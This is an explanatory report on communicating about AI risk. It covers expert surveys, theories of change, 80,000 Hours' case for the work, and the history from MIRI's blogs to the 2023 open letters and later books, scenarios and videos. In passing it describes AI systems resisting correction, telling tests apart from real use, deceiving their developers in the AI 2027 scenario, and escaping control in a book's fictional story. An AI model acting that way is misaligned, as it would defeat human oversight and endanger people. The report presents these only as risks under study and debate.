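# Communicating About AI Risk, as a Side Activity or a Full-Time Job

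## What does it mean to work on AI risk by spreading ideas?

Communicating about AI risk means explaining to people how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and what they or their governments might do about it. Some people do this in their free time, in conversation or on a blog, and others do it for a living as journalists, video makers or press officers. "AI risk" includes humans losing control of AI, someone misusing it, and any other way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The gravest part is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

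### AI risk, and why researchers disagree about it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their AI systems on examples and rewards, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and then test whether the systems behave as hoped. A system might pass the tests and still pursue an aim its developers never intended. Since almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, a capable enough system could have reason to resist correction. The result could be what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), calls loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The tests have meanwhile become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,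 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

People with bad aims can misuse AI even if the AI has no strange aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

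People can take extinction seriously without thinking it likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an improbable harm can deserve as much worry as a probable one if it is severe enough. The probability of extinction remains a matter of opinion, because there are no past cases to count. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version of the question, which asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with high numbers pulled the average up. Headlines then announced a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, a reading that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic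 Risks* disputed.

Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive over a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

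Sceptics doubt AI risk for different reasons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun's p(doom), slang for a person's own probability of an AI catastrophe, as below 0.01%, under the heading that people just won't build unfriendly AI. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that some systems can already propose and test improvements to themselves, but denies that this demonstrates the self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence that the fastest disaster scenarios need. Some doubts come from within the safety field. According to an interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, the researcher Rohin Shah thinks most reported cases of misbehaving models do not much resemble the feared one, a competent AI that pursues an ambitious aim of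 its own, and he expects people to see problems coming.

Others think the whole emphasis is wrong. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. This doesn't quite contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about next year's fraud. But a communicator who tells an audience only that AI researchers fear extinction leaves out most of what those researchers worry about.

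Whether explaining AI risk changes minds depends partly on why people disagree about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so explaining those concepts might persuade some of them. But people who already worry may be more likely to read the arguments, in which case exposure explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. This kind of self-selection does happen among the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean on a similar question.

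### Who spreads these ideas

In this report, a communicator is anyone, paid or unpaid, who spreads ideas about AI risk to an audience. The smallest efforts are hardly an occupation. *Communicating ideas*, a guide by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, which helps people do good with their careers, mentions arguing for an idea sensibly in conversation, recommending a book to colleagues and posting articles on social media. The guide also includes side projects such as a blog, podcast or local discussion group, and academics who write a popular book or go on television part time.

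A creator publishes under their own name on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok or Substack, and usually has to build an audience from scratch. Creators choose their own subjects, but are limited by what viewers will watch and what the platform recommends. Journalists mostly reach a publication's existing audience, and their work goes through an editor. They are "working on AI risk" only in a loose sense, because a reporter's job is to find out what is true about an AI company or a law, and the findings may embarrass people who warn about AI as easily as people who build it.

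In-house communications means doing press, marketing, writing and campaign work as an employee of an organization such as a research institute, an advocacy group or an AI company. The employer makes the final decision about the message. This is perhaps the largest practical difference from working as a creator, since the daily writing, editing and fact-checking can be much the same.

### Four theories of change

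A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity is meant to lead to its goal. Communicators rely on at least four, and they often combine several without saying which.

Recruitment is the theory closest to what 80,000 Hours does. Someone watches a video or reads an essay, comes to believe that the risk is real, learns what skills the field lacks, finds a job or a grant in research or policy, and does work there that lowers the risk. The last step is the weakest, because an organisation with one vacancy hires one person. If an equally good applicant would have filled the place, the field has gained nothing. The measure that matters is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. This is hard to observe even when working directly with candidates and employers. 80,000 Hours also runs a service that finds candidates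 for employers, and after 491 searches since 2023, the charity knew by mid-2025 of about 24 placements in which the search had made some such difference.

A second theory concerns people who already hold power, so the audience can be tiny. The communicator explains the risk to an official or legislator, who understands it and makes a relevant decision differently, which lowers the risk. The idea of losing control of AI has clearly reached policymakers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's Senate Bill 53, among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report; in the European code of practice, as a risk to assess and mitigate; and in a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal. It is much less clear which communicator, if any, deserves the credit. The weak step in this theory is the one from understanding the risk to adopting an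 effective measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Better explanation helps officials see this dilemma but does not resolve it.

Public pressure depends on large numbers of people, so it requires mass outreach, which is communication aimed at the general public instead of a chosen group. Many people hear about the risk, many of them become concerned, and enough of those vote, write letters or march that politicians respond with a law restraining the companies. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, gave the main reason for this route in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi: a pause in AI development would need broad political support, because companies are unlikely to pause on their own.

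This chain seems most likely to break between concern and action. People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still vote on prices or hospitals, because AI has low salience, meaning it ranks low among the things they care about. It is also hard to tell how much credit a campaign deserves. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If that is about right, a campaign that ends in such a restriction may only have brought it forward or improved its wording. Governments also act without any campaign. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models through an export-control directive, which the executive can issue without a popular movement behind it.

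The fourth theory aims at the developers. Engineers and researchers hear the arguments, some accept them, caution becomes something that colleagues expect of each other, and companies test more thoroughly or hold a dangerous system back. Here acceptance has gone surprisingly far. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the same company, sees a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, according to Klainerman. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.)

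The link between such beliefs and action is weak when caution would mean losing money or a lead over competitors. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all given rather high estimates of the risk and have kept building AI. Beliefs may still have some effect. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. It is unclear whether outside communicators had much to do with either, since fear of liability or of regulators might produce the same behaviour.

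### The argument that 80,000 Hours makes

80,000 Hours makes the fullest general case for this kind of work. It has an interest in the conclusion, since it openly says that telling people about neglected problems is part of its own strategy. Todd told Qureshi that communications is a "huge bottleneck" in work on AI. He could point to surveys of organisations as evidence of a shortage of operations staff, but he gave no figure for communications.

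The first claim 80,000 Hours makes is that ideas reach many people at little cost and last. It is clearly right about reach. The charity reports that it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and that its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people. The results mostly met expectations until an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the charity wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. This does not refute the claim, because paid advertising is only one channel and perhaps a poor one for a complicated subject. But it does suggest that the cost of reaching people is a bad guide to the cost of reaching people who will act.

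Second, the charity argues that few people spread socially important ideas in a concerted way, because there is usually no money in it and defying accepted opinion is uncomfortable. For AI risk, that is now only partly true. Karanam describes years of headlines full of extinction warnings, and a book that told readers everyone would die. There is less demand for duller material, such as what an incident-reporting rule would require of a company, or why two surveys of the same profession seem to disagree. Todd says that everyone talks about AI but very few people have internalised what is happening. He may well be right, though this is an impression and would be difficult to measure. If he is, the neglected work is helping people understand AI, and another frightening video won't necessarily do that.

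The third claim is that the most successful communicators achieve far more than the typical ones. This is certainly true of audience size. Fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have over 100,000 subscribers, and competition is one reason 80,000 Hours' *Public communication* only sometimes recommends becoming a public intellectual. But audience size doesn't measure effect, and the charity's own best example had hardly any audience. Viktor Zhdanov lobbied the World Health Organization to begin the campaign that eliminated smallpox, and according to the charity, the proposal passed by two votes. The narrow margin makes this a rare case where we can almost tell what would have happened without him. The effect of communication is harder to isolate in the charity's other famous example, Rosa Parks. She worked as a seamstress and gave her spare time to the civil rights movement, but she had also trained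 in civil disobedience, and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, planned the bus boycott with her while the movement pressed a legal case. We can't tell from her story how much of the result was due to communication and how much to organisers and lawyers.

The charity also picked both examples because they succeeded. If a few people produce most of the effect, most communicators will have much less effect than the average. A funder who backs fifty communicators can accept forty-eight failures, but someone with one career should probably expect a result near the typical one unless there are early signs to the contrary.

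Then there is the line that mobilising two people to support an issue is "potentially twice as impactful as working on it yourself". The word "potentially" carries a lot of weight. The extra work that results is roughly

number of people mobilised × their effort compared with yours × the share who would not have acted otherwise.

Suppose the communicator persuades two people who work as hard and as well as the communicator would have, and who would otherwise have done nothing for the cause. The product is then 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and the claim is true. But supporting an issue usually means doing less than working on it. If the two supporters put in a tenth of the effort, and there was an even chance that each would have done so anyway, the product is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. One should still subtract whatever good the two would otherwise have done with those hours.

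Several influences may also get credit for the same recruit. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the factors important for their getting involved, while personal connections ranked first among the largest influences on how much good they could do. If a friend, a podcast and a course each get credit for recruiting the same person, adding up their recruits counts that person three times.

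Whether 0.1 is a good result depends on what the person gave up for it. A tenth of a full-time worker would be an excellent result for someone who spent a few evenings on it, but a poor one for a capable researcher who gave up research.

### A recruitment example

Suppose a creator spends half a year on one long video about AI risk. The numbers here are invented. The video gets 200,000 viewers, and ten of them, or one in 20,000, later take jobs in AI risk research or policy and credit the video. Six of the ten would have taken such jobs anyway, through a friend or another video. If the other four each stay in the field for five years, half a year of the creator's time has produced 20 extra years of work.

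| Invented assumptions | People who act | Would have acted anyway | Extra people | Extra years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 60% | 4 | 20 |
| One viewer in 200,000 acts | 1 | 60% | 0.4 | 2 |
| Almost all would have acted anyway | 10 | 96% | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both changes together | 1 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A tenfold change in either assumption cuts the result tenfold. (The 0.4 means about two extra people for every five such videos.) In the third row, the increase from 60% to 96% cuts the remainder tenfold, from 40% to 4%, and the whole benefit of the video comes from that remainder. The change doesn't look large because both 60% and 96% could be described as "most of them". For an audience that goes looking for videos about AI risk, 96% is not an absurd guess.

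With one such error, the video is still worth more than half a year of the creator's own research, provided the recruits are about as good at research as the creator. If both errors occur, twenty-six weeks of effort yields about ten weeks of work.

There are few real figures to compare with this. The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and the charity knows of 142 people who found a position that year through its job board, or one for roughly every 47,000 visits. It thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times higher, or about one for every 16,000 visits. The invented rate of one in 20,000 falls inside that range, but the comparison is loose. One person may visit many times, so the rate per person must be higher than the rate per visit. The job board also lists work on other causes, and people who open a careers website are already thinking about a new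 job, unlike most people who open YouTube. The 142 may also include people who would have found a similar job without the board. To estimate their share, the charity would have to ask people what they would have done otherwise, and many will not know.

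## How did public communication become part of the AI risk field?

Recruitment was the first theory of change the field acted on, and for about twenty years it was nearly the only one. People who worried about AI risk wrote for the few readers who might join them in research. They didn't turn to the general public in earnest until 2023, and some still doubt that this was wise.

### Blogs, a fan fiction and a work of philosophy

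The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit now in Berkeley, California, began with the opposite of its present message. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided he had been completely wrong about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

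From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. Much of this work happened on blogs. Yudkowsky wrote almost daily for Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then for LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. His essays from those years, known as the Sequences, are mostly about evidence, probability and self-deception, with AI as one subject among many. He hoped that readers who learned to think clearly about ordinary things would also follow the argument about AI.

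His most popular work of the period hardly mentions AI. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published free online chapter by chapter from 2010 to 2015, is fan fiction in which a scientifically educated Harry runs experiments on magic. A reader who came to AI risk this way typically had to enjoy a story of over 600,000 words, find LessWrong, and then work through hundreds of essays. Few people would do all that, but the movement wanted a handful of unusual researchers, so losing everyone else hardly mattered to it.

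The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) for academics. The dense book, published by a university press, discusses how a machine might exceed human intelligence and then gain power, and why its makers would struggle to give it the right goals. It became a bestseller anyway. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Scientists now had a respectable book to cite, although critics later said it also helped start a race to build the kind of AI it warned about.

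The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the same year, also began with experts. In January 2015 it held a meeting of AI researchers in Puerto Rico, closed to the press, and then published an open letter asking for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed. The letter was worded mildly enough that a researcher could sign it without holding any view about extinction.

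### Why most of the field avoided the general public

Most people in the field thought they needed more research. If alignment is a technical problem, another good mathematician can help solve it, but worried voters can't. So MIRI aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work. Its leaders also thought an international halt to AI development would obviously be hard to agree on and enforce, so until about 2023 they put more hope in a technical solution, even though they saw very little technical progress.

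People in the field also had friends in the AI companies. In a 2022 essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in the field read, wrote that it was as if environmentalists and oil companies belonged to one community and went to the same parties. Safety researchers worked inside the companies, and some of the founders had started out concerned about AI risk. A public campaign against AI development could have ended these friendships and whatever influence came with them. It might also have slowed the careful companies while the careless ones carried on.

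Credibility was another concern. A scientist who tells a newspaper that AI might kill everyone may lose standing with colleagues, because the claim sounds like the plot of a film. Gretta Duleba, who joined MIRI in 2023 to manage its communications, still encountered this concern. In her 2024 communications strategy for MIRI, she reports that several people advised her to stay well inside the Overton window, the range of opinions that one can voice in public without seeming extreme. They told her to protect status and credibility and not risk any by being weird. Others feared that a simplified version of the argument would do more harm than silence.

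These were serious reasons, but hardly anyone had tested one premise behind them, that ordinary people would react badly. When MIRI's staff started talking to the public and to policymakers in 2023, they were surprised by how reasonable the response was. This doesn't show that people would have listened in 2013, because by 2023 anyone could open ChatGPT and see that something had changed. Still, the field had not tried very hard to find out. According to a recap by MIRI's communications team, one employee, Rob Bensinger, had handled MIRI's public communication largely by himself since 2014.

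### Three texts in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release, three short texts brought the risk of human extinction from AI into ordinary news coverage.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while labs and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. The letter specified that other AI research could continue. Its concerns included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control, so someone with no interest in superintelligence could still find a reason to sign.

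On the first day, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. The count later passed 31,000, but it isn't a good measure of expert opinion because anyone could add a name and some of the early names were false. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter leaked on social media before its planned release and that people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

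Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4"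 meant. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

A language-model researcher whom Murray interviewed for the University of California had another reason for not signing. He thought the models were "misleadingly intelligent" because they were impressive enough for companies to put them into critical applications but too unreliable to be used there.

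The institute replied that one can work on present and future harms at once. This only partly answers the complaint, which was that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One can measure whether it does, but neither side offered measurements in 2023. The institute also replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a fair proxy for a system's power, which answers Mitchell's question reasonably well. None of the leading labs announced a six-month pause.

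Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, as he explained in TIME on 29 March. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted governments to track all GPUs sold (the chips that companies use to train AI), and to be willing both to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if enforcement required it.

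According to MIRI, this was the magazine's most visited page for a week. It came up at a White House press briefing within a day. A reporter first asked about the pause letter, and the press secretary pointed to the administration's existing blueprint on AI and said that a comprehensive process was under way. The reporter then read out the line about everyone dying, and people laughed. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on.

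Effective altruists argued about whether the article had helped. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on their main forum, one participant expected it to destroy the field's credibility with people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan insane because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war that would kill everyone before AI did. Its defenders said that any enforceable treaty ultimately rests on force, and that Yudkowsky was only being frank about it. Hardly anyone in the debate asked outsiders what they thought. One participant sent the article to four friends who had nothing to do with AI, which is too few to generalise from, but at least two of them thought it made sense to slow down or add safeguards. One of these two also found the article overwrought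 and thought the argument had missing links.

Much of the discussion focused on a few words about airstrikes. Over the next two days, Yudkowsky clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that he meant states should enforce the ban even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. The original wording supports this reading, but most people who heard about the article probably never saw the clarifications.

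The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, avoided this problem by keeping its statement of 30 May 2023 to 22 words. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposes no specific action. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explaining that a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that people who disagreed about remedies could still agree on the statement.

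More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak more freely. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of that award, did not sign. This time the names were checked. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

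Hendrycks told Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". But the statement was at least as much for other experts. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hendrycks called the signing a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private, and said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers. If he was right, each person who kept quiet had made the worry look rarer, which made others more likely to keep quiet too.

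Critics immediately objected that AI was still too immature to pose an existential threat, and that biased and wrong answers were the more pressing problem. As Roose noted, the pause letter, which called on the leading AI companies to make a substantial sacrifice, had got few signatures from them. Their chief executives did sign the statement, which required no sacrifice. The statement is therefore good evidence of what the heads of AI companies were willing to say in 2023, but little evidence of what they were willing to give up.

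### MIRI puts communication ahead of research

MIRI changed course more than anyone else after that spring. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) stated without qualification that broad public communication and policy change were the new top priority.

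Bourgon had two reasons. The first was that MIRI's own research had gone badly. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in 2020 that the effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The second was that people outside the field had begun to listen. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. The decision therefore depends on how hopeless alignment research seems, and someone more hopeful about it than MIRI has no reason to follow MIRI's example.

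Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that MIRI was best at research, and that the greatest need was for technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for regulators, government scientists and decision makers at the labs. One reader commented that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that this was too few to conclude that the problem was out of reach. Another worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and the next few years brought real or apparent progress, it would lose too much credibility to switch to any other message. Someone replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, people *should* trust it less.

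Duleba's communications strategy followed in May 2024. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) everywhere. The main audience was policymakers and their staff, then the advisers they listen to, then the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. MIRI would also keep talking to technical people, partly because they were best able to catch its mistakes.

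Duleba rejected the advice to be diplomatic. She wrote that plenty of other organisations already were, and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also argued that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that nobody would agree to a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown after hearing only a softened argument for it. The last point seems the strongest, though it only helps those who want a shutdown. Someone who wants an incident-reporting law may do better with a milder message. Duleba offered no evidence that bluntness works, and admitted that MIRI found it hard to measure which of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews had any effect.

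The plan distinguished "wave" content, such as news interviews and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years. The idea was that someone would hear about AI risk on a talk show, look MIRI up, read something longer, and then subscribe to a newsletter that kept the subject in mind. MIRI decided to start with rock content: a new website, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for details the book would have to leave out. It chose not to organise protests or build frightening demonstrations of AI, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

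Progress was slow at first. The communications team had two people at the start of 2024, and Duleba found it hard to hire writers who wrote very well, kept to valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one new recruit conceded that six months of output might look disappointing and attributed this to the team's standards: "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". The change did not bring a larger budget either. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years.

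### A scenario, a book and a film

Three longer works followed in 2025 and 2026, each in a form that the field had seldom used for a general audience.

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast, came out online in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly. Scott Alexander helped turn the forecast into a readable story. In it, a fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its research, China steals one of them, and the people in charge find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. The reader can then choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

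A scenario like this replaces a general worry about loss of control with particular steps that critics can attack one at a time. In the most detailed attack, a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the model behind the dates had explosive growth built into its equations, with little justification. Many readers also took the 2027 in the title for a firm prediction, although Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2028 and some of his coauthors expected a longer wait. But the scenario found an audience. US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it, and a YouTube adaptation by 80,000 Hours drew millions of views.

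MIRI's short book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared in September 2025. It argues that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding the result, that a superintelligence made this way would have goals nobody chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. The middle of the book is a fictional story about an AI that escapes control. Material that didn't fit went onto a companion website, much as planned in 2024. The book made the *New York Times* bestseller list, which ranks books against others in a given week but doesn't show how many people bought or finished them.

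Reviewers disagreed sharply. The *Guardian* was fairly sympathetic. *New Scientist* headlined its review "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says", and Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* called the book's authors the useful idiots of AI doomsaying. Becker thought the book helped the AI industry by taking the industry's grandest claims about superintelligence at face value. Gebru and her colleagues had made a similar criticism of the pause letter. Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers in the field, had a different complaint. She shares much of the concern, but thought the book did too little to defend its assumption that AI would jump suddenly to superintelligence, on which much of its case depends. Her review is probably more worrying for a communicator than the hostile headlines, because she was willing to be convinced.

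*The AI Doc* (2026) is a documentary for people who wouldn't read a forecast or a book. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who made the Oscar-winning *Navalny*, was about to become a father. In the film, he asks people who fear AI, people who welcome it and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. Unlike the book, the film also presents the optimists' views. The size of its audience is hard to establish. MeteoWeb (2026), an Italian news site, reports millions of views but gives no source.

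### Audience, medium and tone by late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letters show how the audience had widened. In 2015 the institute asked AI researchers to support more research, and in 2023 it asked AI labs for a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. The comparison is rough, because a bigger campaign can collect more signatures even if opinion hasn't changed. The requirement for public buy-in is perhaps the more important change, because it gives the public a say in whether anyone should build superintelligence, whereas earlier letters used the public mainly as a source of pressure on labs and governments.

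Communication about AI risk had moved towards video. MeteoWeb, summarising a *Washington Post* report, describes viral videos of Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and sponsored posts by the science presenter Hank Green. MIRI helped to pay for a month-long camp in July 2026 at which nearly 60 creators had to post a short video every day. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that one mentor, the video essayist CJ the X, had earlier told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys".

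The demands had become harsher than in early 2023, when a six-month pause had sounded radical, but the tone had become lighter and more personal. A creator at the camp said that many AI safety people talk like robots, and that he wanted to fill the gap by being goofy. The organisers tried to convince creators that they didn't have to mention AI. They wanted creators to build trusting audiences around whatever they cared about, and some might take up AI later.

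Yudkowsky's fan fiction had worked in much the same way, with entertainment first and AI much later, if at all. But while the camp's videos could be as short as fifteen seconds, his readers had to get through hundreds of essays before they reached the argument, and most who got that far understood it fairly well.

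## What can people do alongside another job?

Someone with a full-time job in another field can explain AI risk in many ways, from a conversation over lunch to a book that takes years. The times in this table are rough estimates because guides to this work seldom list the hours required.

| Form | Rough time | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Under an hour each, after perhaps 20 hours of reading | One friend or colleague |
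| Recommending a book, article or video | A few minutes each | Friends, family, colleagues |
| Posting on social media | 1–3 hours a week | Followers, and now and then many strangers |
| Blog or newsletter | 5–10 hours a week | Hundreds or thousands of regular readers, after some years |
| Talks and local groups | 10–20 hours for a first talk, 2–5 hours a week for a group | Students, clubs, workplaces |
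| Media appearances by academics | 2–5 hours each | A large audience that is only half listening |
| Book | 1,000 hours or more | Readers willing to spend several hours on the subject |

Conversation takes the least time, but it requires enough reading to answer follow-up questions. Even technical colleagues may not know the basic arguments. In one sample of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the reason almost any aim could lead an AI to resist correction. The most common mistake is probably to keep arguing after the other person has lost interest.

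Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held conversations like this with close to 100 AI researchers in 2022, as a project separate from the university. Gates thought it helped to be friendly, to know the arguments, and to have credentials that the researchers respected. In a follow-up some months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly one in seven said they had done something new at work because of it. The real effect may be smaller, since they were answering the person who had interviewed them, but this is still a lot for an hour's conversation. Gates then asked for someone to take over the project, expecting to have no more time for it.

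People can recommend something to read or watch that explains AI risk better than they could. This takes little skill beyond knowing the other person's taste, and the main danger is choosing something that doesn't suit them. For example, a sceptical engineer may never open a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A social media post has to make one point quickly, and it is hard to plan for the strangers it might reach. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* describes what happened when the author's post about AI safety spread widely and led to a series of calls. The author expected callers who were already convinced and needed a next step, but many wanted an introduction to the whole subject. Of the 41 people the author counted, 12 were still waiting because the author didn't have time to talk to everyone. The author concluded that they should have set up an intake form sooner.

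Persistence matters most in blogging. 80,000 Hours advises aspiring writers to write every day if they can, even if only a few hundred words, and suggests that someone who posts monthly without success try writing a lot more. As an "extremely rough" guide for people who may want a career in communication, it considers a newsletter promising if it has over 5,000 subscribers after two to four years. But a blog with 300 readers could be more useful than one with 5,000 if thirty of the 300 draft technology policy.

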